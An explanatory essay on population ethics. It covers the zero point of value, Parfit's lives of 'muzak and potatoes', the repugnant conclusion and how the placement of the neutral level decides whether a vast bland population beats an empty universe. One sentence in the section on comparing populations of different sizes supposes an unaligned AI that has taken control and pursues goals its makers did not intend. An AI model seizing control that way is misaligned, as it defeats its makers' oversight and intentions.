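# The Zero Point of Value and the Worth of a Sentient but Bland Future

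## What are the zero point of value and a life of muzak and potatoes?

A scale of value orders things from worse to better. Its zero point separates positive value from negative, so things above it are better than nothing and things below it are worse than nothing. Philosophers need a zero point when they ask whether something should exist at all, most often when comparing whole futures or populations of different sizes.

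A universe could be full of minds that never suffer, are seldom bored and feel only faint pleasure. Two people may agree completely about what these minds feel and still disagree about whether this universe is better than an empty one, because they put the zero point in different places. Someone who puts it just below such minds will say the universe is better than an empty one, while someone who puts it just above them will say it is bad, and worse the more minds it holds.

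The example comes from the British philosopher Derek Parfit, who described a vast population whose members have only "muzak and potatoes" in *Overpopulation and the Quality of Life* (1986). Muzak is the bland recorded music played in shops and lifts. Parfit did not think that creating such a population would in practice produce the greatest possible sum of happiness, because it takes so many resources just to raise each person to the level where life begins to be worth living. Other kinds of minds may not need so many resources to reach that level. In *No Easy Eutopia*, an essay on how good the future could be, Moorhouse and MacAskill (2025) consider a civilisation that can design beings in very different ways, and in which digital beings may far outnumber biological ones.

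### Well-being, lives worth living and totals

Well-being is how well a life goes for the one who lives it. A singer who delights millions may have low well-being if she is miserable herself. Philosophers disagree about what well-being consists of, and Moorhouse and MacAskill list three main accounts. Hedonists hold that only good and bad conscious experiences count. Objective-list theorists add goods such as knowledge, friendship and the appreciation of beauty. Preference-satisfactionists hold that a life goes well when the one living it gets what they want. In everyday life, the three accounts have similar practical implications, because money, health and education improve well-being on all of them. The accounts differ more over a mind with faint pleasures, no friends and few wants. If it wants only muzak and potatoes and has both, its life goes well on the preference-satisfactionist account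 but less well on the other two.

A life worth living is one with positive well-being, meaning that it is good for the person living it. An ordinary happy life is the obvious example. Parfit imagined lives below the zero point, those of innocent people whose lives are "much worse than nothing", and who would kill themselves if their torturers did not prevent it. Most people can confidently say which of these lives is above zero and which is below, but still have no idea where the zero point lies between them.

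On the total view, a population's value is the sum of its members' well-being. Ten people at a level of 8 make 80, and twenty-five people at a level of 4 make 100, so the second population is better. Parfit compares this to two bottles that are each more than half full, which together hold more than one full bottle. The chief rival in his essay, the average principle, favours the ten people at 8. The total view needs a zero point to calculate its sums, whereas the average principle can rank these two populations without one, since 8 is higher than 4 wherever zero lies.

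Expected value is the average of an outcome's possible values, weighted by their probabilities. A coin toss between a future worth 100 and a future worth 0 has an expected value of 50. People choosing between policies that affect the far future are nearly always choosing between gambles like this.

### Zero for a moment, for a life and for a future

Philosophers discuss a zero point of value for a moment of experience, for a whole life and for a whole future, and it is easy to confuse a claim about one with a claim about another.

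The zero for a moment, or hedonic zero, is an experience that is neither pleasant nor unpleasant. The Victorian utilitarian Henry Sidgwick argued in *Methods of Ethics* that if pleasures differ by definite amounts, those amounts must be measured from some starting point, which he called the "hedonistic zero, or perfectly neutral feeling". He thought the need for a zero was even clearer when weighing pleasures against pains, because pain then counts as a negative quantity of pleasure, and there must be a point where consciousness passes from one to the other. His argument does not require anyone ever to be in a perfectly neutral state, though Sidgwick thought people often come very close to it.

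Sidgwick thought common experience contradicts Epicurus's claim that freedom from pain is the highest pleasure, which would put a painless mind at the top of the scale. He thought it equally wrong to treat neutral feeling as the mind's normal condition. In his view, the ordinary business of living brings a healthy person, free of pain and tedious work, frequent moderate pleasures, "alternating rapidly with states nearly or quite indifferent". He called the exact placing of feelings around zero an ideal, and added that we can never tell how close to it we have come. He also reported Plato's worry that relief from pain is really a neutral state and seems pleasant only by contrast with the pain before it. If Plato was right, people can misjudge even whether a feeling is positive, neutral or negative.

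The zero for a whole life is the neutral level, the well-being of a life that is neither good nor bad for the one who lives it. Even a strict hedonist, who gets the value of a life by adding up its moments, should distinguish the neutral level from the hedonic zero. Suppose a woman is awake for sixteen hours a day and feels nothing either way for thirteen of them, while she rides the bus, works at her desk and folds laundry. A headache gives her one hour at −2, and dinner with friends gives her two hours at +3, so her day totals +4. A life made of such days is good, although she spends more than four fifths of her waking time at the hedonic zero. A man who spends eight hours of each day at +3 and eight at −3 has a life at the neutral level, even though hardly any of its moments are neutral.

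The gap is even wider for anyone who is not a hedonist. If the woman spends some of her blank hours at the desk proving a theorem, an objective-list theorist may count the proof as a further good in her life, regardless of what she felt while working on it.

The zero point for whole futures, or baseline, is the outcome that people assign the value zero when they compare futures. Moorhouse and MacAskill set theirs using gambles. They use "eutopia" for a future at least nearly as good as the best that humanity could feasibly reach. Suppose that someone can choose either some other future for certain or a fair coin toss that brings eutopia on heads and near-term extinction on tails. On their definition, eutopia is more than twice as good as the other future exactly when the toss is the better option. Let *E*, *F* and *X* be the values of eutopia, the other future and near-term extinction. The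 toss has the expected value ½*E* + ½*X*. For this to exceed *F* exactly when *E* is more than twice *F*, *X* must be 0, so the definition places near-term extinction at zero.

Setting human extinction at zero is a convention, much as sea level is a convention for measuring mountains. Another possible baseline is an empty universe, which may differ in value from human extinction. If humanity died out, other animals would presumably go on living, and if their lives were on the whole bad for them, the sum of well-being after extinction would be negative even though extinction is zero on the scale. An empty universe has no lives to add up, so on the total view its value is zero without the need for a convention. A universe in which every life was at the neutral level would then be exactly as good as an empty one.

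### Parfit's populations from A to Z

Parfit draws two possible results of population growth as blocks. The width of a block represents the number of people, and its height represents how well off each of them is. Everyone within a block is equally well off, so that inequality does not complicate the comparison. Block B is twice as wide as block A but lower, because its people have worse housing, more crowded schools and less unspoilt countryside. Each life in B is still more than half as much worth living as a life in A, so B is better on the total view. By the same reasoning, C is better than B and D is better than C, with each population larger and worse off than the one before. The series ends with Z, an enormous population whose lives are "not much above the level where they would cease to be worth living".

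Parfit says a life can be in that position in two ways. It may contain ecstasies that make its agonies seem just worth enduring, or it may be "painless but drab". He asks his readers to imagine that the lives in Z are of the drab kind. Nothing in them is bad, but people have only muzak and potatoes, with little happiness and little else that is good.

Parfit had made nearly the same choice two years earlier in his main work on the subject, *Reasons and Persons* (1984). There he described the drab life as "uniformly of poor quality", with very little happiness, but did not say that it was free of pain. Such a life might include a constant dull ache, which the life he described in 1986 cannot. Making the life painless also removed a source of disagreement. To judge a life of ecstasies and agonies, a reader has to decide how much bliss makes up for how much torment, and people differ widely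 about that. The only doubt about a painless life is whether its small goods have any value.

Parfit first stipulates that lives in Z are slightly above the level at which life ceases to be worth living, and only then offers muzak and potatoes as an illustration of what such a life might contain. Readers who think that a life of muzak and potatoes would be worthless are therefore objecting to the illustration, and Parfit could replace it with a somewhat better life without changing the level of Z. The stipulation also doesn't help anyone who starts with a description of a bland life and wants to know its value. The 1986 passage leaves open whether a life of muzak and potatoes would be above zero.

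In *Can We Avoid the Repugnant Conclusion?* (2016), Parfit called his own illustration "too simple". He argued that people like us would not all have barely worthwhile lives under such conditions. Some would compose long poems in their heads or work on intellectual problems, as some political prisoners have managed to live fairly well in solitary confinement, and others would find their lives worse than nothing. He proposed to fill the drab version of Z with beings psychologically much simpler than humans. His example of lives just worth living was those of early sentient animals with enough slight pleasures, like those of cows munching grass or lizards basking in the sun. These lives are bland because of the kind of mind that lives them, whereas the blandness in 1986 seemed to come from deprivation. This version is closer to the universe of faintly contented minds in the opening example.

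In a second thought experiment in the 1986 essay, Parfit imagines one person's choice between a hundred more years of extremely high quality, the Century of Ecstasy, and an endless life of muzak and potatoes, the Drab Eternity. If each drab day has the same small value, and values add up, the eternity must eventually contain more total value than the century. Parfit would still choose the century. He says that each drab day "would be worth living", but that no amount of that value could be as good for him as the Century of Ecstasy. One can therefore think muzak and potatoes vastly inferior to the best things in life and still place them above zero.

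### The repugnant conclusion

The total view's ranking of A and Z leads to what Parfit named the repugnant conclusion. According to the version in *Reasons and Persons*, for any possible population of at least ten billion people who all have a very high quality of life, some much larger imaginable population would be better, other things being equal, "even though its members have lives that are barely worth living". Parfit found this "very hard to accept".

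Sidgwick had come near it before him. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Repugnant Conclusion*, Sidgwick argued that utilitarians should want a population to grow past the point of highest average happiness, up to the point where total happiness is greatest. The difficulty arises, according to the same entry, for every moral theory, utilitarian or not, on which well-being matters at least when all other things are equal.

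One objection is that cases this remote can't test a moral principle. Parfit had some sympathy with this objection when it was applied to Robert Nozick's "Utility Monster", a being who gains more happiness from any resources than everyone else loses by giving them up. For the monster to outweigh all of humanity, its life would have to be millions of times as much worth living as ours, which nobody can picture. Z is easier to imagine, because we can picture a barely worthwhile life and need only suppose that there are very many of them. Some philosophers answer that nobody can really grasp such large numbers, or how much value that many lives could add up to. Parfit was not persuaded, because he thought we understand well enough the belief that no number of such lives would be better.

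Parfit argued in 1986 that Z repels people because its lives are barely worth living and because most of the good things in life have gone. He tried to separate these reasons by imagining that each person in Z has, once in a lifetime, one of the best experiences or activities, while "all the rest is muzak and potatoes". He found this version less repugnant, but still found it hard to believe that it would be better than ten billion excellent lives. Some of the resistance to Z therefore comes from regret at what the world has lost, which people can feel without believing that the lives in Z are bad, or even neutral, for those who live them.

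On the total view, by contrast, the regret matters only through its effect on each person's well-being. The view's verdict depends entirely on the stipulation that a life in Z is barely positive, because total well-being can grow without limit as lives are added only if each life contributes an amount above zero, however small.

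## Why does the place of zero decide whether a huge bland population is good?

Without Parfit's stipulation that every life in Z is slightly better than nothing, the value of Z depends on where the neutral level lies, so it helps to write that level into the total view. If *N* people all live at a level of well-being *w*, and *z* is the neutral level on the same scale, then the value of the population is

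*V* = *N*(*w* − *z*)

A population's value is the sum of *w* − *z* for each person, where *w* is the person's well-being and *z* is the neutral level. Anyone below the neutral level adds a negative amount. Critical-level views, as Thornley explains, also subtract a constant from each person's well-being before adding, but that constant may be above the neutral level.

Philosophers usually leave *z* out of the formula because they choose a scale on which it is 0, as Bossert, Cato and Kamaga do in *The structure of critical sets*. This causes no problems while everyone agrees about which lives are neutral. When people disagree, it is clearer to fix the numbers for the lives and let *z* vary, so that 0 need not be the neutral level.

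### Two worlds

World A contains ten billion (10¹⁰) excellent lives at welfare level 100, and World Z contains a trillion (10¹²) bland lives at level 1. Nebel (2022) uses similar levels in *Totalism without Repugnance* to illustrate excellent lives and lives barely worth living. With the neutral level at 0, A is worth 10¹⁰ × 100 and Z is worth 10¹² × 1, so they tie at 10¹².

Suppose someone accepts every fact about these lives but puts the neutral level at 2. Each excellent life is then worth 98, so the value of A falls by only 2%, to 9.8 × 10¹¹. Each bland life is worth −1, so the value of Z falls to −10¹². If the neutral level is −2 instead, A is worth 1.02 × 10¹² and Z is worth 3 × 10¹².

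| Neutral level *z* | Value of A | Value of Z | Z compared with A | Z compared with an empty universe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| −2 | 1.02 × 10¹² | 3 × 10¹² | better | better |
| 0 | 10¹² | 10¹² | equal | better |
| 0.5 | 9.95 × 10¹¹ | 5 × 10¹¹ | worse | better |
| 1 | 9.9 × 10¹¹ | 0 | worse | equal |
| 2 | 9.8 × 10¹¹ | −10¹² | worse | worse |

Z is better than A only if the neutral level is below 0, but Z is better than an empty universe whenever the neutral level is below 1. Someone who puts the neutral level at 0.5 can therefore deny that Z is better than A and still think Z is far better than an empty universe.

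The range of neutral levels at which Z is better than nothing but worse than A shrinks as Z grows. With ten times as many bland lives, Z would tie with A at a neutral level of about 0.9, and with a hundred times as many, at about 0.99. The tie approaches 1, the level of the bland lives. If Z is large enough, almost any neutral level makes it either better than A or worse than nothing.

A high neutral level makes the repugnant conclusion easier to accept, because lives barely worth living are then better. According to Nebel, some philosophers defend the total view by arguing that people underestimate such lives, which may be no worse than those of affluent Westerners. But the total view also implies the negative repugnant conclusion, which says that for any number of horrible lives, some number of lives that fall just short of being worth living would be worse. As Nebel points out, the higher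 the neutral level, the more repugnant this becomes, because the lives just below it are better. If a billion people suffer lifelong torture at a level of −900 and the neutral level is 2, their lives are worth −9.02 × 10¹¹ in total, which is less bad than the −10¹² of World Z. Someone who holds the total view and puts the neutral level at 2 must therefore prefer a billion tortured lives to a trillion painless, drab ones.

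### Where the neutral level drops out

Take two populations that both have *N* members, one at level *w*₁ and the other at level *w*₂. The difference in their value is

*N*(*w*₁ − *z*) − *N*(*w*₂ − *z*) = *N*(*w*₁ − *w*₂)

and *z* has cancelled out. If better music raised every life in Z from 1 to 1.5, the gain would be 5 × 10¹¹ whether the neutral level was −2, 0 or 2. People who disagree about the neutral level can still agree about any policy that changes only how well a fixed number of people live.

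When the numbers differ, *z* stays in. For a population of *N*₁ people at *w*₁ and another of *N*₂ people at *w*₂,

*V*₂ − *V*₁ = (*N*₂*w*₂ − *N*₁*w*₁) − *z*(*N*₂ − *N*₁)

The last term is the neutral level multiplied by the difference in numbers. Z has 9.9 × 10¹¹ more people than A, so raising the neutral level from 0 to 2 lowers Z by 1.98 × 10¹² relative to A. An empty universe has no people, so each extra point of *z* lowers Z by 10¹² relative to it. We make this second kind of comparison when we ask whether a bland future made by an unaligned AI (one that has taken control and pursues goals its makers did not intend) is better than an empty universe.

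### Temperature, mass and well-being

Whether such sums make sense depends on what kind of scale can measure well-being. Nebel's *The Sum of Well-Being* compares well-being with several physical scales. The Mohs scale of hardness only ranks minerals. Diamond is 10, topaz 8 and gypsum 2, but diamond is not as hard as topaz and gypsum put together. Celsius is an interval scale, which measures differences as well as order, so warming a room from 10 to 20 degrees is as large a change as warming it from 20 to 30. But its zero is only the freezing point of water, so two objects at 2 °C do not have a combined temperature of 4 °C. The 4 measures only their combined distance above freezing. The gram scale is a ratio scale, on which zero means no mass, so it makes sense to add masses or to call one object twice as heavy as another.

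An interval scale is enough to rank populations of the same size, because only differences in well-being matter there. When the sizes differ, the totals also depend on where zero is, so an arbitrary zero gives an arbitrary ranking. Suppose someone adds 50 to every number on the well-being scale, so that the lives in A are at 150 and those in Z at 51. The totals are then 1.5 × 10¹² for A and 5.1 × 10¹³ for Z, although nobody's life has changed. If the neutral level was 0 before, it is now 50, and subtracting it from each life restores the tie. Relabelling the scale changes *w* and *z* by the same amount, so the value of each life, *w* − *z*, stays the same. People who agree about *w* but disagree about *z* really disagree about which lives are better than nothing.

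Blackorby, Bossert and Donaldson (1999) showed in *Information Invariance in Variable-Population Social-Choice Problems* that ranking populations of different sizes requires more information about well-being than ranking populations of a fixed size. Without that information, impossibility results follow. According to Nebel, if we use only the information in an interval scale, which has no meaningful zero, and make some modest further assumptions, adding people improves a population exactly when they are better off than its average member. If everyone is in agony at −100, adding people in agony at −90 would then be an improvement. Nebel finds this unacceptable, and it is a strong reason to look for a meaningful zero.

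Nebel thinks that picking out a level and calling it zero is not enough to produce a ratio scale, just as calling the freezing point of water zero doesn't make it the absence of temperature. We can add lengths by laying two rods end to end, and he looks for a similar way to combine amounts of well-being. One candidate is to imagine a single person living one life after another. A life would have zero well-being if adding it to any such sequence made the sequence neither better nor worse. But a person can reasonably think her life good without wanting to live it over and over, and she may care about the order in which the lives come. Nebel finds difficulties with his other candidates too, and ends up unsure whether people's well-being has a sum.

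The formula *N*(*w* − *z*) can be read without supposing that the world contains a total quantity of well-being. *Ethics without numbers* (Nebel 2023) describes a way of ranking populations that singles out one level of well-being, measures how far each life is from it, and combines the distances. Reading the formula this way still requires a reason for singling out that level rather than another.

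Simon Knutsson objects that calling a total of happiness minus suffering positive requires both to be measurable on the same ratio scale, and he notes that most people who have considered the matter reject such precise measurement. The objection is weaker against World Z than against World A, because the painless lives in Z contain no suffering to subtract.

One might also doubt that a single number can capture how well a life goes. In *Totalism without Repugnance*, Nebel considers giving each life two numbers, one for important goods, which might include friendship and knowledge, and one for trivial goods, such as mild sensory pleasures. One compares totals of important goods first and uses trivial goods only to break ties. World A is then better than World Z however many bland lives Z contains. Nebel rejects this ordering as too extreme, but even someone who accepted it would have to place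 a zero. World Z and an empty universe both have zero important goods, so whether Z is better than an empty universe depends on whether a bland life's number for trivial goods is above or below zero.

### When the neutral level is uncertain

Suppose that someone thinks the neutral level is equally likely to be 0 or 2. The expected value of World Z is then

½ × 10¹² + ½ × (−10¹²) = 0

This person is certain that Z is either enormously good or enormously bad, but its expected value is exactly zero. The same doubt hardly affects World A, which has an expected value of 9.9 × 10¹¹.

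If the person raises the probability of the lower neutral level to 60%, the expected value of Z rises to 2 × 10¹¹. Each percentage point moved from one hypothesis to the other changes it by 2 × 10¹⁰, the value of two hundred million excellent lives at 100 each. The choice of hypotheses matters as much as the odds. If the person also considers a neutral level of −2 and thinks all three levels equally likely, the expected value of Z is 10¹², as high as if the neutral level were certainly 0. This is because, when *N* and *w* are known, the expected value is *N* multiplied by the amount by which *w* exceeds the probability-weighted average of the possible neutral levels.

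*Expectational Total Utilitarianism Is Implied by Social and Individual Dominance* (2023) proves that combining the total view with expected value in this way follows from fairly weak assumptions. One is, roughly, that an option is better for society if it turns out better however the uncertainty resolves. Another, which applies only to people who are certain to exist, is that a person's prospects are better if they give her a better chance of reaching any given level of well-being. Applying the same rule to doubts about *z* is a further step, because the neutral level, unlike a coin toss, is not an event that will turn out one way or another. Someone who rejects this step has no grounds for saying that the two possibilities for Z cancel out.

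The calculation also assumes that both hypotheses share a unit, so that a point of well-being is worth the same whether the neutral level is 0 or 2. Suppose instead that an excellent life is worth 100 on either hypothesis. With the neutral level at 2, the excellent lives in A are worth only 98 in the old units, so every value on that hypothesis has to be scaled up by about 2%. World Z is then worth about −1.02 × 10¹² if the neutral level is 2, and at even odds its expected value is about −10¹⁰ instead of 0. A shared unit is easy to defend here, because the hypotheses agree about the size of every difference in well-being and disagree only about which level is neutral. Whole moral theories may not agree on anything comparable, and *Moral Uncertainty* (MacAskill, Bykvist and Ord, 2020) has a chapter on the problem of comparing them.

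Some apparent doubts about *z* are really doubts about *w*. Fanciullo's *Imprecise Lexical Superiority and the (Slightly Less) Repugnant Conclusion* contrasts the drab version of Z with a population whose lives are as wonderful as those in A but last only about a minute. If both kinds of life are at level 1, the formula gives both populations the same value. Yet many people would be sure that a minute of ecstasy is better than nothing but unsure whether a lifetime of muzak and potatoes is. They should ask whether the drab lives belong at 1. Moving those lives down to −1 and keeping the neutral level at 0 also makes World Z worth −10¹², but it leaves World A at 10¹².

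### Three meanings of "on the boundary"

Someone who calls a bland future "on the boundary" between good and bad may mean that its total value is near zero. This is a much stronger claim than saying each life is near the neutral level. If the neutral level is 1.01, a bland life at 1 is only a hundredth of a point below it, but a trillion such lives are worth −10¹⁰, about as bad as a hundred million excellent lives are good. For World Z to matter no more than one excellent life, each bland life would have to be within about a ten-billionth of a point of the neutral level.

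The phrase may also mean that we don't know whether the future is good or bad, even though a great deal is at stake either way. For example, someone may be sure that the neutral level is either 0 or 2 but have no idea how likely each is, and so not know whether World Z is good or bad. This ignorance is no reason for indifference, just as not knowing whether a bottle contains a cure or a poison is no reason to think that drinking from it doesn't matter.

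Or the speaker may have calculated an expected value and found that it happens to be zero, as it is for World Z at even odds. Someone who cares only about expected value and must choose immediately between Z and an empty universe may then be indifferent between them. But this indifference disappears as soon as the person finds the slightest reason to think one neutral level more likely than the other.

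Suppose the choice can wait until the person has learned which neutral level is correct. If it is 0, she creates World Z and gains 10¹². If it is 2, she leaves the universe empty and gets 0. At even odds, waiting has an expected value of 5 × 10¹¹, compared with 0 for choosing now. If she gives the lower neutral level a 60% probability, choosing now is worth 2 × 10¹¹ and waiting is worth 6 × 10¹¹, so waiting still adds 4 × 10¹¹. These sums leave out any loss from delay, but that loss would have to be very large to outweigh such gains.

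If the neutral level is exactly 1, World Z has zero value, and nothing she correctly learns about the neutral level will give her a reason to prefer either Z or the empty universe. If she is indifferent between them today, she could remain so after the inquiry, and the answer would then have no value to her.

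## What makes a life neutral?

To find *z*, we need to know what a neutral life is like. By definition, it is neither good nor bad for the one who lives it, but that doesn't tell us which lives are neutral. Philosophers have proposed several criteria, and a bland life tests them well because it is so close to neutral. Imagine a being called Dot who lives for eighty years. She feels faint, steady pleasure and never suffers. She has few wants, no friends and no interest in anything beyond her next meal.

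Parfit wrote that a good life is "better than nothing". Brown (2023), in *Better than nothing*, points out that this phrase is puzzling when applied to a whole life. A diner who wanted ketchup but gets vinegar may say it's better than nothing, meaning that chips with vinegar are better than plain chips. A dying man who thinks his last week would be worse than nothing is comparing his life with that week to his life without it. But if we take away the whole of Dot's life, she has no remaining life to compare it with.

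### Comparing a life with never existing

The most direct reading of "nothing" is never existing. On this reading, Dot's life is good if it is better for her than never existing, bad if it is worse, and neutral if the two are equally good for her.

The philosopher John Broome rejects such comparisons. He argues that if living were better for Dot than never living, then never living would have been worse for her, but there would have been no Dot for it to be worse for. *The Value of Existence* (Arrhenius and Rabinowicz, 2015) quotes him alongside the economist Partha Dasgupta, who says that the unborn are not a class of people, so it makes no sense to give them any degree of well-being, even nil. Bykvist (2007), in *The benefits of coming into existence*, agrees that nothing has value for people who don't exist, "not even neutral value". He thinks we can benefit people by creating them, but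 only in the sense that we create things that are good for them, not that we make them better off than they would otherwise have been.

If these philosophers are right, defining a neutral life by comparison with never existing would leave no life good, bad or neutral. Brown thinks it better to separate the question of whether a life is bad from the question of whether conceiving the person harmed them. For example, if Annabelle has a wretched life and resents her parents for conceiving her, we can be sure that her life is bad and still doubt that they harmed her, since she would not have had a better life if she had never existed.

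The dispute matters for comparisons with an empty universe. Many people find it obvious that one outcome can be better than another only if it is better for someone. Arrhenius and Rabinowicz combine this principle with the claim that existing is never better or worse for anyone than not existing, and apply both to a choice between two futures. Everybody has an excellent life in one future, and different people have hellish lives in the other. Neither future is better for anyone, so neither is better. By the same reasoning, an empty universe would be no better than one full of torture and no worse than one full of bliss. Most philosophers have given up the principle rather than accept results like these, but one could also try to answer Broome.

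Melinda Roberts answers him by assigning zero well-being to people who don't exist. In a world without Nora, Roberts says, Nora has no properties, and that empty set adds up to zero well-being. Arrhenius and Rabinowicz object that this is contradictory, because having zero well-being is a property. They argue instead that "better for" is a relation between two states of affairs and a person, and that it holds only if all three exist. States of affairs are abstract and exist even when they aren't actual, but a person might never have existed. Dot exists, so her life can be better for her than never existing. If she had never existed, the relation would not have held, so it doesn't follow that never existing would have been worse for her.

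Nils Holtug goes further, arguing that existence can be better or worse for a person than never existing, and that in an important sense, failing to come into existence can harm someone. Fleurbaey and Voorhoeve (2015), in *On the social and personal value of existence*, also say that if a potential person would have had a good life, we can coherently regard never existing as worse for him. Ingmar Persson similarly defends the claim that things can be better or worse for people even in worlds where they don't exist. Bykvist and Campbell (2020), in *Persson's Merely Possible Persons*, call this claim seemingly paradoxical.

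Arrhenius and Rabinowicz suggest a way to explain how Dot's life could be better for her than never existing, even if a non-existent person has no level of well-being. They ask what her guardian angel, who cares only about her, would prefer. The angel would prefer a good life to none, and no life to a miserable one. This answers Broome's objection, but it doesn't tell us where zero lies, because the angel's preference depends on whether Dot's well-being is positive, which is what we wanted to know. If we put ourselves in the angel's place, people who disagree about the value of faint pleasure will also disagree about what the angel would prefer.

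The reply also makes the repugnant conclusion harder to avoid. Suppose we make everyone in World A slightly better off and add an enormous number of people whose lives are barely good. If existing can be better for someone than never existing, this change is better for everyone, including the people added. Now suppose we distribute well-being equally, so that everyone has a life only just worth living. Arrhenius and Rabinowicz argue that on any reasonable view that disvalues inequality, some such equal population will be at least as good as the unequal one. It is then better than World A, which is the repugnant conclusion. They say one could take this as an argument for the repugnant conclusion, or as a reason to doubt the seemingly irresistible principle that a change is an improvement if it is better for everyone.

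### Worth starting and worth continuing

The philosopher David Benatar compares life with never existing and concludes that coming into existence is always a harm. But he thinks a life can be worth continuing even if it was not worth starting, just as a student may be right to finish a degree she should never have begun. In his view, death is usually bad for the person who dies, and suicide is rational only in some cases.

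Belshaw (2012) reaches a similar position through a different argument. He argues that coming into existence is bad for babies, as it is for many animals, and so it was bad for us. But most of us now have worthwhile lives, and it would be bad for us to stop existing.

Benatar's best-known argument rests on an asymmetry between pleasure and pain. Philosophy Now's *The Goodness of Existence* illustrates it with a man called Xavier. If Xavier exists, his pain is bad and his pleasure is good. If he never exists, the absence of pain is good even though nobody enjoys it, but the absence of pleasure is not bad, because it deprives nobody. So never existing has an advantage over any life that contains pain, and Benatar thinks it has no disadvantage.

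Dot is a strange case for this argument because she has no pain. Never existing would spare her nothing, so under this argument, creating her does not harm her. If missing out on pleasure does not count against never existing, creating her does not benefit her either, and her life is neutral. But the argument also implies that if she had one mild headache in eighty years, it would have been better never to create her, however much pleasure she felt on the other days.

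Many critics deny the asymmetry. Draper (2023), in *Benatar and Beyond*, accepts it but denies that it makes never existing better. To see how both could be true, suppose that a life contains pleasures worth 50 and pains worth 5, for a total of 45. If the person never exists, the absence of pain is a good worth 5, and the absence of pleasure, being neither good nor bad, is worth 0. Never existing then scores 5, so the life is still far better. Benatar's conclusion requires the further claim that the 50 points of pleasure are no advantage over having none, which doesn't follow from the claim that their absence isn't bad.

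In these sums, pain counts twice, once as an evil in life and once because life forgoes the good of its absence. The asymmetry therefore raises the amount of pleasure needed to make up for a given amount of pain. It requires no extra pleasure in a life without pain, so any pleasure at all makes Dot's painless life better than nonexistence.

### Indifference to going on

Comparing continuing to live with dying is easier than comparing existing with never existing, because the same person lives both the longer and the shorter life. In *Should We Value Population?*, Broome (2005) proposes that the benefit of continuing to live is the difference between how good your life will be overall if you go on and how good it will be if you die. In *A Life Worth Living*, a chapter of his book *Weighing Lives* (2004), he defines a neutral level of well-being at a time as one at which living longer is as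 good for you as not living longer. The review of *Weighing Lives* in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews explains that Broome sets this level at zero, assigns a value of zero to a life spent constantly at it, and values other lives by adding up their well-being at each moment, measured from that level.

Dot's life is positive by this definition if each further year of faint pleasure is good for her. She may not care whether she has another year, but Broome's definition concerns what is good for her, not what she wants. He rejects the view, which he traces to Epicurus, that extending a life is normally neutral, because it would make every level of well-being neutral. He also distinguishes this zero from the level at which adding a person to the world is neutral. Bykvist (2007) notes that Broome sets the second level higher.

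Brown applies such a definition to whole lives by comparing each life with otherwise identical ones that ended earlier. A life is good if longer versions are always better than shorter ones, bad if they are always worse, and neutral if length makes no difference. On this test, Dot's life gets a little better every day. A life of constant pain that slowly eases may seem to be improving, but it gets worse every day because every day adds more pain.

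Brown proves that no definition of this kind fits every possible theory of well-being. Such a definition can work if all lives approach the same value as they get shorter, but on some theories they don't. A hedonist might judge a life by its average pleasure per hour instead of its total. Dot's average is the same after a minute as after eighty years, so her life is neutral under the definition. So is a life of constant ecstasy, which this hedonist thinks is much better. The definition also fails if some fact about a life matters equally however short the life is. For example, someone may think it is bad for Dot that her makers designed her to be content with so little, and equally bad whether she lives for a minute or eighty years.

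A related test is whether we would be indifferent between living through a life and skipping it. The answer depends on who is imagining the life. A novelist might find eighty years as Dot unbearably boring, though Dot would not be bored. Dot herself may have no opinion about whether to skip her life, because she never thinks about it as a whole.

### Balanced lives and empty lives

We could also define a neutral life by its contents, as one whose goods and bads exactly balance. Brown doubts that this always makes sense. Saying that an evening's drinking was more good than the hangover was bad sounds to him like saying that a brick is more hard than a pillow is soft. We might instead compare the amounts of pleasure and pain, but some hedonists think pain matters more. If each unit of pain counts double, a life with 12 units of pleasure and 8 of pain is worth −4, and a life with 1 unit of pleasure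 and 2 of pain is worth −3. The second life is better, even though only the first has more pleasure than pain.

We can avoid this problem by comparing each life with an empty one, which contains nothing good or bad. Brown's example is a person who spends her whole life in a coma. If pain counts twice as much as pleasure, the life with 12 units of pleasure and 8 of pain is worth −4, so it is bad. If Dot has 40 units of pleasure and no pain over her eighty years, her life is worth 40 however heavily we weigh pain.

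Some people think the life in a coma would itself be bad, so they must think it contains something bad, such as the absence of pleasure. Brown asks how they would measure the amount of pleasure that is absent. The answer could decide how we value Dot's life, because she has missed an enormous amount of pleasure if we count what a human being could have felt in eighty years, but very little if we count only what she is capable of feeling.

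Another way to make an empty life bad is to treat existence as a cost. On a theory that Brown describes, a life's value is

*x* − *d*α

where *x* is its pleasure minus its pain, *d* is its length and α is a fixed charge for each year. If α is 1, Dot's 40 units of pleasure fall short of the 80 she needs, and her life is worth −40. Now suppose that someone is about to die and we can extend her life either by eighty years like Dot's or by one year of agony at −30. The agony costs her 31, including the charge for the year, and the eighty bland years cost her 40. The theory therefore recommends the agony. That is a strong reason to reject it, at least for anyone who thinks faint pleasure is good for the person who feels it.

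### Where the theories of well-being put zero

For a hedonist, a life is neutral when its pleasures and pains cancel out, whatever weight the hedonist gives to pain. Dot's life is pleasant and painless, so on this view it is good. Her lack of friends, knowledge or achievements doesn't reduce its value, although a life with more of these would probably contain more pleasure.

Desire theories differ on where the zero point lies. One version counts satisfied desires as good and frustrated desires as bad. Dot has a few simple desires and satisfies them, so on this version her life is slightly good. If she felt pleasure but desired nothing, not even more pleasure, her life would be neutral. Another version holds that satisfying a desire only removes the badness of having it unmet, which would make Dot's life neutral even with her desires satisfied.

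On another version, one life is better than another if it is rational to prefer it. This ranks lives but doesn't establish which of them is neutral, just as ranking runners doesn't establish who is fast. To find the zero point, we have to compare Dot's life with another, such as the life in a coma, and ask whether it is rational to prefer hers. We can't always answer by adding up the parts of her life because, as Brown notes, it might be rational to want more of one thing only when we already have enough of another.

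On an objective-list theory, a life is neutral when the goods and bads on the list balance. If pleasure is on the list, Dot has one good and no obvious bads. The dispute is over whether her lack of friendship and knowledge is itself bad or merely the absence of goods. If it is merely an absence, her life is slightly good, but if it is bad, it could easily outweigh her faint pleasure. A list theorist might think that having no friends is bad for a human being but not for a lizard, and would then have to decide which of them Dot resembles. Philosophers who think the same things are good for every being that can fare well or badly cannot draw this distinction.

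### Is it good just to be conscious?

On all of these theories, the value of a life comes from what it contains. The American philosopher Thomas Nagel suggested in "Death" (1970) that experience itself also has value. If we set aside everything in experience that makes life better or worse, he wrote, what remains is "not merely neutral: it is emphatically positive". On his view, a life can therefore be worth living even when it contains more bad than good.

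Nagel did not think that keeping a body alive has this value in itself. He expected almost everyone to be indifferent between dying now and falling into a coma that lasts until death. On this view, an unconscious life would be worth nothing, while a conscious but bland life, without pleasure or pain, would be good. Anyone who defines a neutral life as an empty one therefore needs to specify whether "empty" means unconscious or bland.

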